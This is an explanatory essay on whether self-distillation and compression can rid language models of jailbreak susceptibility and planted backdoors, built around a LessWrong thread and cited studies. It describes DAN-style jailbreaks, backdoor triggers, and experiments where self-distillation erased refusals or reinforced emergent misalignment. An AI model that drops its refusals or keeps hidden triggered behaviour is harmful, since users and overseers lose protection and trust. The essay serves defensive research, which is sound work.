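# Self-distillation and network compression as defences against jailbreaks and backdoors

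## The proposal and the terms it uses

Distillation trains one neural network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model as the student, an earlier copy of it, or a model with the same architecture, meaning the same layout of layers and connections. Engineers mostly use distillation to save money, since a small student can replace a large teacher and costs much less to run. Some people in AI safety hope that retraining a model on its own ordinary outputs might preserve its useful abilities while removing unwanted behaviour, such as dropping its safety rules when a user phrases a request cleverly, or giving a hidden response that an attacker has planted.

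*Penalize Model Complexity Via Self-Distillation* is a two-paragraph post dated 4 April on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers in AI safety. Its pseudonymous author, research_prime_space (2023), argued that each round of self-distillation leaves a simpler function than the last, so complicated power-seeking behaviour would probably disappear after several rounds if it did not help the model on its training data. A commenter, scasper, agreed and wanted more research on using distillation and other ways of compressing networks to make them robust and rid them of backdoors. scasper suggested two experiments. The first would test whether a chatbot that gives in to "DAN-type prompts" could become robust to them through "self-distillation on non-DAN-type prompts", and the second whether self-distillation or something similar could "more effectively scrub away undetectable trojans". research_prime_space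 expected the first to fail and the second to make no difference. A third commenter, quetzal_rainbow, objected to the original post, saying that power-seeking helps with quite a broad range of tasks. Nobody in the thread reported having tried either experiment.

### Refusals and jailbreaks

A language model takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write an answer, the software samples a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text, which gives it most of its knowledge. They then adjust it in a stage called post-training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of recent gains in capability to this stage.

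Models also learn to refuse during post-training. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes the leading chatbots of that year as trained for language modelling, instruction following and safety. For safety, developers typically ask people or another AI system which of several answers is better, then train the model to make the better kind more likely. When a request is harmful, the better answer is a refusal. A refusal is therefore a learned output like any other, and the model puts high probability on the tokens that open one in contexts that resemble those in its safety training.

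A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Wei and colleagues define the attack using two prompts. The first, P, asks for something the model has learned to avoid. The attacker submits a modified prompt, P′, and the attack succeeds if the model gives an on-topic response to P. When P′ is the original request surrounded by jailbreak text, P can be called the "plain prompt" and P′ the "wrapped prompt".

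DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", is the best-known wrapper from ChatGPT's early months. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) describes a 22-year-old college student who got ChatGPT to adopt a devil-may-care persona and give opinions it would normally decline to give. Many variants followed. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts shared online between December 2022 and December 2023 and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. The jailbreaks were long, averaging 555 tokens, and came from 803 user accounts.

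Wei and colleagues trace this unintended weakness to two features of ordinary training. The first is competing objectives. The model has learned both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a wrapper can bring the two into conflict. On their account, DAN works this way because it gives many instructions about how to play the character. The second is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so there are inputs that the model can handle competently but on which it has never learned to refuse. Both explanations have some experimental support, since the researchers used them to design attacks that outperformed existing ones on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. However, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats them as a prominent hypothesis and describes the specific reasons for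 these failures as insufficiently understood.

### Backdoors

A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger, such as an odd phrase in a prompt or a small patch in the corner of an image. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so routine testing does not reveal the backdoor.

The paper that scasper linked to, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), concerns a stronger version. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate classifier and keeps a "backdoor key". With the key it can take any applicant's file, change a few insignificant bits (the last digits of the requested amount, say) and guarantee approval. The key computes a suitable change for each file,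 so there is no single trigger for the bank to discover. "Undetectable" means that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one without the key. The paper's constructions concern classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and scasper does not say in the second question how far the result should carry over to chatbots.

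Security researchers treat jailbreaks and backdoors as separate problems. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists backdoor poisoning separately from direct prompting attacks. The distinction matters for a defence based on retraining. A defender can download hundreds of DAN-style prompts and test the retrained model against them, but only the attacker knows a backdoor's trigger. However, a backdoored model has a clean counterpart, the model that honest training would have produced, and a defender could in principle recover it by removing what the poisoning added. A chatbot that falls for DAN has no such counterpart, at least among its own earlier versions, so to resist DAN it has to refuse in a setting where it never reliably did.

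### How distillation works

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave distillation its name and usual form. The developer first chooses a set of inputs, called the transfer set, which for a chatbot is a list of prompts. The developer then runs the teacher on them and records either the text it generates or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. These probabilities, called soft targets, are more informative than the text. Finally, the developer trains the student on the same prompts until its probabilities match the teacher's. In an on-policy variant, the developer uses training text generated by the current version of the student rather than taking it from a fixed dataset.

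"Match" needs a measure of mismatch. The standard one is the cross-entropy between the teacher's probabilities p and the student's probabilities q, summed over the possible tokens i:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(i) ln q(i)

Suppose that only three tokens could open the reply to some harmful request, and that the two models rate them as follows.

| Token | Teacher p | Student q | −p ln q | p ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
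| "Sorry" | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.4852 | 0.2355 |
| "Sure" | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.2408 | −0.0811 |
| "Well" | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.1609 | −0.0693 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.8869 | 0.0851 |

The cross-entropy is 0.887. Of this, 0.802 is the teacher's entropy, −Σ p ln p, which measures the uncertainty in the teacher's own choice and would remain even if the student matched the teacher perfectly. The other 0.085 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Since the teacher's entropy is fixed, lowering the cross-entropy lowers the KL divergence by the same amount. Training does this by adjusting the logits, the raw scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is q − p, which is −0.2 for "Sorry" and +0.1 for each of the others. A training step moves against the slope,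 so it raises the logit for "Sorry", lowers the other two, and makes the student slightly more likely to refuse.

If the developer has only sampled text, the target for each sample puts probability 1 on the token the teacher wrote. The student's loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.693, when that token is "Sorry" and 1.204 when it is "Sure". Averaged over many samples, the loss is again 0.887, but training is noisier.

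Hinton and colleagues added a temperature T, which divides every logit before the softmax. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. At T = 2, the teacher's 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 become roughly 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, so the less likely options count for more in the loss. They wanted this because the small probabilities carry a good deal of information. In one experiment with handwritten digits, they removed every 3 from the transfer set. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they corrected its general bias against that answer. It had apparently learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher assigned to 3 when shown certain other digits. Sampled text conveys much less of this information per example.

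Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, point out that an ideal training procedure would make the student converge to the teacher. Any improvement therefore has to come from the ways in which real training falls short of the ideal, such as a finite set of examples and an optimiser that finds only an approximate solution. These shortfalls can help when training text is scarce, where *Self-Distillation for Data-Scarce Language Model Pretraining* reports that self-distillation curbs overfitting better than weight decay, a common remedy. That result does not show whether they also help against jailbreaks or backdoors.

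### Which weights the student starts from

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and students differ in the weights they have at the outset.

A same-weights student starts with a copy of the teacher's weights, an option that takes relatively little compute for a large chatbot. At the first step p and q are equal on every prompt, so the slope q − p is zero and training the student to match the teacher exactly doesn't change it. The student learns only if the targets differ from its current outputs. That difference can come from chance variation in the sampled text, a lower sampling temperature, a filter that discards bad answers, or the use of an older copy of the model as the teacher. The student also starts with everything else in the teacher's weights, including any backdoor, and keeps it unless the updates happen to disturb it.

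A separate student starts from the weights of another trained model. It does not start with the teacher's backdoor, but it has its own susceptibility to jailbreaks and could conceivably have its own backdoor. A fresh student starts from random weights, so it has no learned behaviour before training. This separates it most completely from the teacher but takes by far the most compute, because a chatbot student has to learn language from scratch.

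research_prime_space described self-distillation as training "a new model" on the old one's predictions, which sounds most like a fresh student. scasper did not specify the student in either question. For backdoors in particular the answer could easily depend on it.

### Compression, and how to measure success

scasper's first comment also mentioned network compression, which covers two techniques. Pruning removes weights, or whole neurons, usually the ones that seem to contribute least. Quantisation rounds the weights to a coarser scale: with four bits per weight, for instance, there are only 16 values to choose from. Hinton and colleagues also speak of distillation as compression when the student is smaller than the teacher, but the mechanism is different. Pruning and quantisation alter the existing weights directly, whereas distillation works through the teacher's outputs.

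Researchers judge all of these defences mainly by the attack success rate, the share of attacked or triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. If a chatbot answers 50 of 200 jailbreak prompts, the rate is 25%. Studies count success differently. Wei and colleagues, for example, count any on-topic answer, whether or not it is accurate. The rate also means little without the rate for plain prompts to compare it with. Shen and colleagues measured an average rate of 0.857 for Dolly, an early open-source model, with no jailbreak text, so a jailbreak had few refusals to overcome.

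Two further measures identify defences that reduce attack success by damaging the model. Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, often because they look like harmful ones. A chatbot that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. For backdoors, the false trigger rate is the share of inputs without a trigger that produce the planted behaviour. It shows whether retraining has removed that behaviour or only weakened its link to the trigger, so that it now appears at random.

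An attack success rate depends on which attacks were tried. Shen and colleagues found that about 71% of their jailbreak prompts worked less than 10% of the time on the version of ChatGPT released in November 2023. When they changed 10% of the words in the most effective prompts, the prompts' success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%.

Distillation was used earlier to defend image classifiers. In "defensive distillation", a second network of the same architecture is trained on the first one's soft targets. Papernot and colleagues reported that this cut the success rate of adversarial examples (images altered slightly to cause a misclassification) from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that the method stopped existing attacks by inflating the inputs to the softmax. The stronger attacks in their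 *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) succeeded against distilled networks on 100% of images.

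## The case for: repeated copying simplifies a model

Defensive distillation blocked the attacks of its day but left the network's weakness in place. Self-distillation is meant to go further and change the function a network computes, through repeated copying. The argument rests on the idea that hidden bad behaviour adds complexity. A chatbot with a backdoor has to do everything a normal chatbot does, and it also has to detect the trigger and produce the attacker's response, neither of which is needed to answer ordinary prompts. A student that learns only from the teacher's ordinary answers, under a training method that favours simple functions, should therefore pick up the normal behaviour without the backdoor. Any trace of the backdoor that leaks into those answers is probably faint and irregular, and each further round of copying should make it fainter. On this view, the bad behaviour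 disappears well before any useful behaviour does.

research_prime_space thought the argument strongest for one particular history. Developers train a language model on a dataset, somebody fine-tunes it (trains it further) to be deceptive or power-seeking, and the developers then self-distil it on the original dataset, which never called for the added behaviour. The same author preferred self-distillation to pruning and quantisation because it has "decently strong theoretical guarantees" of making the function simpler, and had seen nothing comparable for compression.

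Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020) give the main guarantee of this kind in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*. The Hilbert space here is a space of functions in which lengths and angles are defined, and regularisation means penalising complicated functions during training.

### Why refitting removes the rough parts first

The underlying method is kernel ridge regression, which fits a function f to K labelled examples by minimising

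(1/K) Σ (f(x_k) − y_k)² + c R(f)

The first term is the average squared error. R(f) measures how rough the function is, for instance by its total curvature, and the penalty c sets how much roughness counts. Each choice of R has a corresponding kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Applying the kernel to every pair of training inputs and dividing by K gives a matrix. Its eigenvectors are patterns of labels across the training inputs, and each has an eigenvalue d_j, which is large for patterns that a smooth function can produce and small for jagged ones.

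In terms of these patterns the problem splits into separate, easy ones. Let z_j be the amount of pattern j in the labels and a_j the amount in the fitted predictions. Producing a_j adds a_j²/d_j to the roughness, so the fit minimises

(a_j − z_j)² + c a_j²/d_j

Setting the derivative to zero gives a_j = z_j × d_j/(d_j + c), so a single fit keeps a fraction d_j/(d_j + c) of pattern j. Self-distillation fits again with the predictions as new labels, which multiplies pattern j by the same fraction again. After t fits, including the first, the remaining fraction is (d_j/(d_j + c))^t. With c = 0.1, three patterns shrink as follows.

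| Eigenvalue d | 1 fit | 2 fits | 5 fits | 20 fits | 70 fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.951 | 0.820 | 0.498 |
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.826 | 0.621 | 0.149 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.031 | 0.000001 | about 10⁻²¹ |

After five fits, the smooth pattern keeps about 95% of its size and the jagged one about 3%. If useful behaviour lies in smooth patterns and a backdoor in jagged ones, a few rounds of copying would remove the backdoor with little loss of useful behaviour. Cutting the jagged pattern to about 3% in a single fit takes a heavier penalty of 3.1, which also cuts the smooth pattern to about 76%.

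### Collapse

Borup and Andersen (2021), in *Even your Teacher Needs Guidance*, analyse this version with a fixed penalty. Mobahi and colleagues instead fix ε, the average squared error that the fit may leave, and look for the least rough function within that tolerance. The penalty then depends on the labels. Writing s for √(Kε) and ‖y‖ for the length of the current list of labels, they show that c lies between

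d_min s/(‖y‖ − s) and d_max s/(‖y‖ − s)

where d_min and d_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues. The labels shrink in every round, so ‖y‖ approaches s and both limits rise. Eventually the labels are so small that the zero function is itself within the tolerance. No function is less rough than zero, so the fit returns zero in that round and in every later one. This is roughly what research_prime_space meant by saying that many rounds leave "a constant function", a model that gives the same output whatever the input.

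Mobahi and colleagues also prove that collapse cannot come before round (‖y₀‖/s − 1)/κ, where y₀ is the original labels, s is the permitted error, and κ is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, d_max/d_min. This guarantee can be very weak. If the eigenvalues run from 0.1 to 10, κ is 100, and the formula guarantees five rounds only if the original labels are about 500 times as large as the permitted error. Collapse may come much later than that, but their bound on how quickly the jagged patterns shrink relative to the smooth ones holds only within the guaranteed rounds. If the permitted error is exactly zero, the student reproduces its labels perfectly, so repeated copying changes nothing.

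They also tested the prediction on neural networks by training image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories. The runs started from random weights and continued for more than ten rounds. Accuracy on the original training labels fell over the rounds, while accuracy on new images rose at first and then declined. So the simplification seems to happen in real networks, but it eventually destroys useful ability too. Somebody has to decide when to stop copying, and routine accuracy tests can't show whether a backdoor is gone.

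Mixing the true labels back in prevents the collapse, but it also limits how much the copying can remove. In every round, Borup and Andersen give the true labels weight α and the previous model's predictions weight 1 − α. They prove that repeating this indefinitely gives the same result as one ordinary fit with penalty c/α. If c is 0.1 and α is 0.25, that penalty is 0.4, so the smooth pattern settles at 0.962 of its original size and the jagged one at 0.2.

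*Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation* (Pareek, Du and Oh, 2024) reports a more favourable result for linear regression when the weight can vary from round to round. With the best choice of weights, extra rounds never do harm, and they can reduce the excess error by a factor as large as the number of input dimensions. On real regression tasks, the method cut the error by up to 47%. However, the proof of the largest gain assumes that the true signal lies entirely along the strongest direction in the data. The safety argument needs a similar assumption, that good behaviour lies in the strong patterns and bad behaviour in the weak ones. Choosing the weights also requires validation data with true labels, and a defender who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger has no such data for it.

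The original post has a related gap. It limits its claim to behaviour that doesn't help on the training data, but in pure self-distillation only the first fit uses that data's labels. Every later round shrinks each pattern according to its eigenvalue, whether the pattern is right or wrong.

### Networks learn smooth patterns first

Developers don't train chatbots by kernel ridge regression, so the argument depends on ordinary training having a similar bias. research_prime_space suggested in a later comment that it does, because neural networks have a "simplicity bias" and learn the smooth parts of a function much faster than the rapidly varying parts. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, found that deep networks learn low-frequency functions, which vary broadly without local fluctuations, sooner than high-frequency ones. This connects fairly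 directly to kernels, because kernel theory describes the training of some networks, and those networks learn patterns with large eigenvalues quickly. However, *Spectral methods* (2026) describes this as an explanation "for certain situations".

research_prime_space inferred that copying a trained model should be easier than learning from the original data, since the model has already smoothed the function. The comment's example was a Stanford project that fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on 52,000 examples from GPT-3.5 for $600 and, by research_prime_space's account, made it as good as GPT-3.5. That is an argument about how cheap copying is. Whether the copy leaves bad behaviour behind is a separate matter.

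*On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues, 2023) provides the best later support. It replaces the explicit roughness penalty with gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that developers use in practice, and stops it early. In linear regression starting from zero weights, training for time T takes the teacher a fraction 1 − e^(−dT) of the way to the least-squares solution along a direction with eigenvalue d. The student's fraction is the teacher's multiplied by the same expression for the student's own training time. If both train for T = 1, each gets almost all the way along a direction with d = 10. Along a direction with d = 0.1, the teacher gets 9.5% of the way and the student only 0.9%. Experiments with small neural networks showed the same tendency.

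They then deliberately mislabelled part of CIFAR-100. The teacher had low confidence in the wrong labels, and the student had even lower confidence on those images. The student was also more accurate than its teacher by about 3 percentage points, although the two networks had the same design. This is the closest experimental parallel to the optimists' argument, because the wrong labels are an unwanted addition that the rest of the data doesn't support. The parallel is imperfect because scattered labelling errors have no common pattern for a network to learn, whereas a backdoor attacker usually makes the trigger and the response consistent.

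Nagarajan and colleagues also report cases where the same effect does harm. When a teacher had learned only half of CIFAR-100 properly, copying it made the student worse. Self-distillation also hurts on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, where one teacher they discuss gets only 78% of its own training images right. They suggest such a teacher has not finished learning some important directions, and copying weakens these further. A chatbot's half-learned skills could suffer in the same way.

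A simpler function is also not always better. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, measured frequency in modern image classifiers and confirmed that the bias exists. But changes to training that improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall and lower frequencies only near the examples of each class.

### What the theory counts as simple

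"Simple" in these results means smooth with respect to a particular kernel, which need not match what people mean by a simple or harmless behaviour. Suppose, as an idealised example, that a transfer set contains 10,000 prompts that fall into groups, and the kernel gives two prompts a similarity of 1 if they share a group and 0 if they don't. A habit that affects every prompt in a group of n then has eigenvalue n/10,000, which is 0.5 for a group of 5,000 and 0.0005 for a group of five. With a penalty of 0.001, 99% of the first habit and 0.4% of the second remain after five fits.

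The calculation doesn't depend on how harmful each habit is. Copying preserves flattery almost intact if the chatbot flatters the user in half of its answers, but if the chatbot gives the right answer to an unusual medical question that appears in five prompts, copying removes that answer as thoroughly as it would remove a planted response in five others. In this example "simple" means "common", so the method would work well against bad behaviour that is rare and irregular in the teacher's outputs and badly against anything widespread.

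Some of the behaviour that worries safety researchers may well be widespread. quetzal_rainbow raised this objection about power-seeking, and research_prime_space regarded following a DAN prompt as the simplest policy. If either is right, more regularisation would tend to keep the behaviour.

### How far students depart from their teachers

Since a perfect copy would keep everything, the proposal depends on how the student differs from its teacher. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, measured this using fidelity, the share of inputs on which student and teacher give the same top answer. They trained a ResNet-20, a small image classifier, to copy a network of identical design on CIFAR-100. The student agreed with its teacher on only 79% of its training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000 passes. The student could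 have matched its teacher exactly by learning the same weights, but the optimiser didn't find that solution.

How closely a student matched its teacher depended on its starting weights. Stanton and colleagues started students from mixtures of the teacher's final weights and random ones. With up to 25% of the teacher in the mixture, the student settled on a different and worse solution. With 37.5% or more, it reached nearly 100% agreement with the teacher. Starting from the teacher's untrained weights made no such difference, as those students agreed with the teacher on 77.1% of new images, compared with 77.2% for students started from unrelated random weights.

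This makes the theory hard to apply to a chatbot. A kernel ridge problem has only one solution, so the theorem of Mobahi and colleagues applies to any student, wherever it starts, but a neural network has many solutions, so the starting point matters. A student trained from scratch takes more compute, but it disagrees with its teacher often enough that it could plausibly lose a backdoor during copying. A student that starts with the teacher's weights is already at the teacher's solution, so if its targets are the teacher's exact probabilities, only an explicit penalty on its weights can simplify it.

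Departing from the teacher also does not reliably improve the student. When Stanton and colleagues added synthetic images to the transfer set of a larger self-distilled network, agreement with the teacher rose and accuracy fell, which fits the idea that imperfect copying helps. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that self-distilled students never fully agree with their teachers, but on small datasets those closer to the teacher gained more. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak, statistically non-significant correlation between agreement with the teacher and the student's performance. Fidelity scores measure only how much a student disagrees with its teacher, so a student that disagrees on a fifth of its inputs may have lost a backdoor, some ordinary knowledge, or both.

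The direction of the change matters as much as its size. Nagarajan and colleagues found that students tend to exaggerate their teachers' confidence. In most of their language tasks, students were even more confident than their teachers on examples where the teachers were already confident. *Reversing Emergent Misalignment Using Simple Self-Distillation*, a Stanford student project by Banks, offers weak evidence of the same problem in a chatbot-like setting. It studied a language model with emergent misalignment, broadly bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. Ten rounds of self-distillation reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 23%, but the experiment used one model and one random seed, so the figure is only suggestive. Banks attributes the improvement to a sampling rule that discards the least likely tokens before the model writes its own training text. This rule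 removes misaligned tokens when they are unlikely, but when fine-tuning has already made them likely, self-distillation reinforces them.

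## The case against: a student learns only what the prompts reveal

The sampling rule in Banks's experiment could suppress misaligned tokens only because they appeared, with low probability, when the model answered its training prompts. Sceptics doubt that answers to training prompts reveal jailbreaks and backdoors in any useful way. A DAN prompt and a secret trigger are unusual inputs, and a student trained on other inputs learns about them indirectly, if at all. research_prime_space replied to scasper partly along these lines, arguing that obeying a DAN prompt is simpler than resisting it. Two further objections are that a student starting from the teacher's weights has nothing to learn from the teacher, and that the training prompts will rarely contain a backdoor's trigger.

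### Obeying the prompt is the simple rule

research_prime_space called obedience "the minimum complexity solution" because a model is supposed to act in accordance with its prompt. Three rules that a chatbot might follow make the claim easier to assess.

| Rule | Ordinary request | Plain harmful request | Wrapped harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey every prompt | Answer | Answer | Answer |
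| Refuse harm, however phrased | Answer | Refuse | Refuse |
| Refuse harm unless wrapped | Answer | Refuse | Answer |

A chatbot that the DAN prompt can jailbreak follows something like the bottom rule, which looks like the most complicated of the three. Simplifying that rule could lead the student to drop the special treatment of wrappers, as scasper hoped, or to stop refusing altogether.

The choice of training prompts should affect which rule the student learns. All three rules give the same answers to ordinary requests, so a student trained only on those could learn to obey everything. If the set also contains plain harmful requests, the teacher's refusals rule that out, and the simplest remaining rule is to refuse harmful requests however they are phrased. scasper's "non-DAN-type prompts" could mean either kind of set. However, judging the simplicity of rules by their descriptions in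 English may be misleading. If a wrapper works because safety training never covered that kind of text, the network has no separate exception for wrappers that simplification could remove.

There is some evidence that obedience is simple. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that a pretrained model will follow instructions when three hand-written rules adjust its next-token probabilities, but it doesn't compare the complexity of obeying with that of refusing. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) offers more direct evidence about which behaviour is lost first. It found that, after a disturbance, models tend to keep what they learned in pretraining and forget what they learned in alignment training, which uses far less data. This tendency grew with model size and the amount of pretraining data. Refusals are learned in alignment training, so they would be among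 the first behaviours lost.

Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, saw refusals nearly disappear during self-distillation. They used two 14-billion-parameter chatbots, Qwen3 and Phi-4, and 20 harmful prompts that both models initially refused or answered safely. The teacher was the current model with a short cue added to the prompt, such as "Excellent", and the student was the same model without the cue. The cue alone did not make either model more compliant. After repeated updates on text that the teacher wrote, compliance with unsafe questions in a separate test set rose from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4. These figures are close to the worst case, because the researchers chose the training epoch with the highest scores. When the cue was "Do not help with my request", compliance fell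 or stayed about the same.

So including harmful prompts that the model refuses does not reliably protect its refusals. But the experiment doesn't establish that simplicity was the reason, and the cue made the teacher's targets differ from the student's own answers, which plain self-distillation would not do. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues used random benign prompts in early trials, the models did not become misaligned. When they selected benign prompts that pushed the model towards a known misaligned version, compliance reached 83% for Qwen3 and 70% for Phi-4. An ordinary batch of harmless prompts therefore seems unlikely to remove refusals, though an unlucky or malicious choice could.

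### A copy has nothing to learn from itself

A same-weights student faces a more basic difficulty. Let p_i be the frozen teacher's probability for token i, and q_i the student's, which depends on the student's weights θ. The KL divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p_i ln p_i − Σ p_i ln q_i

Only the second sum depends on θ, so the gradient with respect to the weights is

∇KL = −Σ (p_i/q_i) ∇q_i

At the start the two models are identical. Every ratio p_i/q_i is 1, so the divergence is zero, and the gradient becomes

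∇KL = −Σ ∇q_i = −∇(Σ q_i) = −∇1 = 0

The last step works because probabilities always add up to 1. The result holds for every prompt, so adding more prompts makes no difference. Gradient descent therefore doesn't change the student at the first step or any later one. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) derives the matching result inside the network, where the gradient is the difference between the two sets of probabilities multiplied by the output layer's weights.

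Training on sampled text gives the same gradient on average. If the teacher writes token i, the student's loss is −ln q_i. Averaged over samples at temperature 1, the gradient of this loss is −Σ p_i ∇ ln q_i, which is the expression above in another form. The same argument applies to whole answers if the sum runs over every answer the teacher could write.

Individual samples do change the student, even when its probabilities match the teacher's. Suppose the teacher and student both open a reply with "Sorry" 70% of the time, "Sure" 20% and "Well" 10%. The slope of the loss with respect to each logit still depends on which token is sampled from the teacher.

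| Sampled token | Chance | Slope for "Sorry" | Slope for "Sure" | Slope for "Well" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 0.7 | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| "Sure" | 0.2 | +0.7 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| "Well" | 0.1 | +0.7 | +0.2 | −0.9 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, call unmodified self-training a "fixed point" for this reason. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, tested the prediction by training a small Qwen3 model on its own answers to 3,000 questions over five rounds. Their standard procedure trained on each answer twice and used top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens. The entropy of the model's answers fell by 60%, from 0.293 to 0.117, so the answers became much more predictable. When they sampled without altering the model's probabilities and trained on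 each answer once, entropy stayed flat, at 0.292 in the first round and 0.296 in the last. This result agrees with the derivation, though it comes from only one random seed.

In the same run, the model's average confidence on separate multiple-choice questions still drifted downwards. The derivation shows that the expected gradient is zero, which rules out a systematic push but allows side effects on inputs outside the training set, where a backdoor's trigger would be.

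### What can move the student

In practice, several common choices give a student that starts with its teacher's weights something to learn, but what it learns may not specifically counteract a jailbreak or a backdoor.

Sharper sampling is the easiest to add. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, so the student learns to output "Sorry" more often. Zhang and colleagues changed the temperature and discarded unlikely tokens, which raised the share of programming problems solved by one 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 42.4% to 55.3%. The training answers did not need to be correct for the model to improve. In one test they sampled at temperature 2 without discarding any tokens, and the model still rose to 48.1% even though about 62% of the outputs contained no usable code.

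Their analysis also indicates the limits of this kind of training, which pushes each discarded token down by an amount equal to its current probability in that context. A bad response that appears in 1% of ordinary answers gets a noticeable push, but a backdoor response with a probability of one in a billion gets practically none. Any push it does get applies in the ordinary context, and the trigger may activate the response through quite different parts of the network.

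A filter changes the student's targets by rejecting some answers. If it rejects answers that comply with harmful requests, the student can learn to refuse, but the judgement comes from the filter, not from self-distillation. Filtering by the model's own confidence is no substitute. When Sumit and colleagues kept only the answers the model was more confident about, its overconfidence got worse, though they tested this with only one seed.

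Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step. The distillation loss counteracts the shrinkage only where it would change the answers to the training prompts, so weights that serve only the backdoor can fade. Distillation could weaken a backdoor this way, but slowly. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, a weight loses about 1% of its size in 10,000 steps if the loss does not counteract the decay.

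The pushes in the table cancel exactly only over infinitely many draws, so finite samples add noise, which can erase some of what the model has learned. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that generating the training data from the initial model was not enough to prevent forgetting. But *RL's Razor* (2025) found that the amount a model forgets follows the KL divergence between its new and old outputs on the training task, which suggests that a student whose answers have barely changed has forgotten little. There is also no particular reason for sampling noise to erase a backdoor before it erases useful knowledge. Developers can damage the weights much more heavily by adding random noise to them directly, then repair the model with distillation.

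The last option is to give teacher and student different prompts, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did with their cues. In *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026), the student gets a harmful request with the attack text and the teacher gets the same request without it. For harmless requests both get the same prompt, so the gradient is zero where the student still matches the teacher, and this part of the training limits how far the student drifts. However, the useful signal comes from attack prompts, which scasper's version was meant to work without.

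### A rare trigger hardly ever comes up

research_prime_space gave the most extreme version of the objection for backdoors, arguing that if nobody can feasibly find an input on which a backdoored model and the original model differ, distilling one amounts to distilling the other. The objection also applies to ordinary backdoors that are less well hidden, because a rare trigger will probably be missing from the training prompts.

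Suppose that each prompt independently has a one-in-a-million chance of containing the trigger, and that the developer uses 52,000 prompts, the size of the Stanford dataset that research_prime_space mentioned. The chance that the trigger appears at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^52,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.052) ≈ 0.051

or about 5%. An even chance would take about 693,000 prompts, and a 95% chance about 3 million.

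The figure of one in a million is an assumption, and the real frequency depends on which trigger the attacker chooses. If prompts were random strings from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a given three-token trigger would appear at one position in 125 trillion, on average. A trigger that occurs in one prompt in 100, such as a common first name, would appear in about 520 prompts in the Stanford set.

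In self-distillation, training on prompts that contain the trigger doesn't help the defender. The student is trained to match the teacher's response, which is the attacker's chosen response when the trigger is present. The student therefore learns the backdoor, or keeps the one it already has, unless something other than the teacher rejects that response.

The 95% chance that the prompts miss the trigger helps a fresh student, which starts without the backdoor and would then see no example of it to copy. A same-weights student starts with the backdoor and would keep it, because its expected gradient is zero on the prompts it sees and none of them would teach it to respond differently to the trigger.

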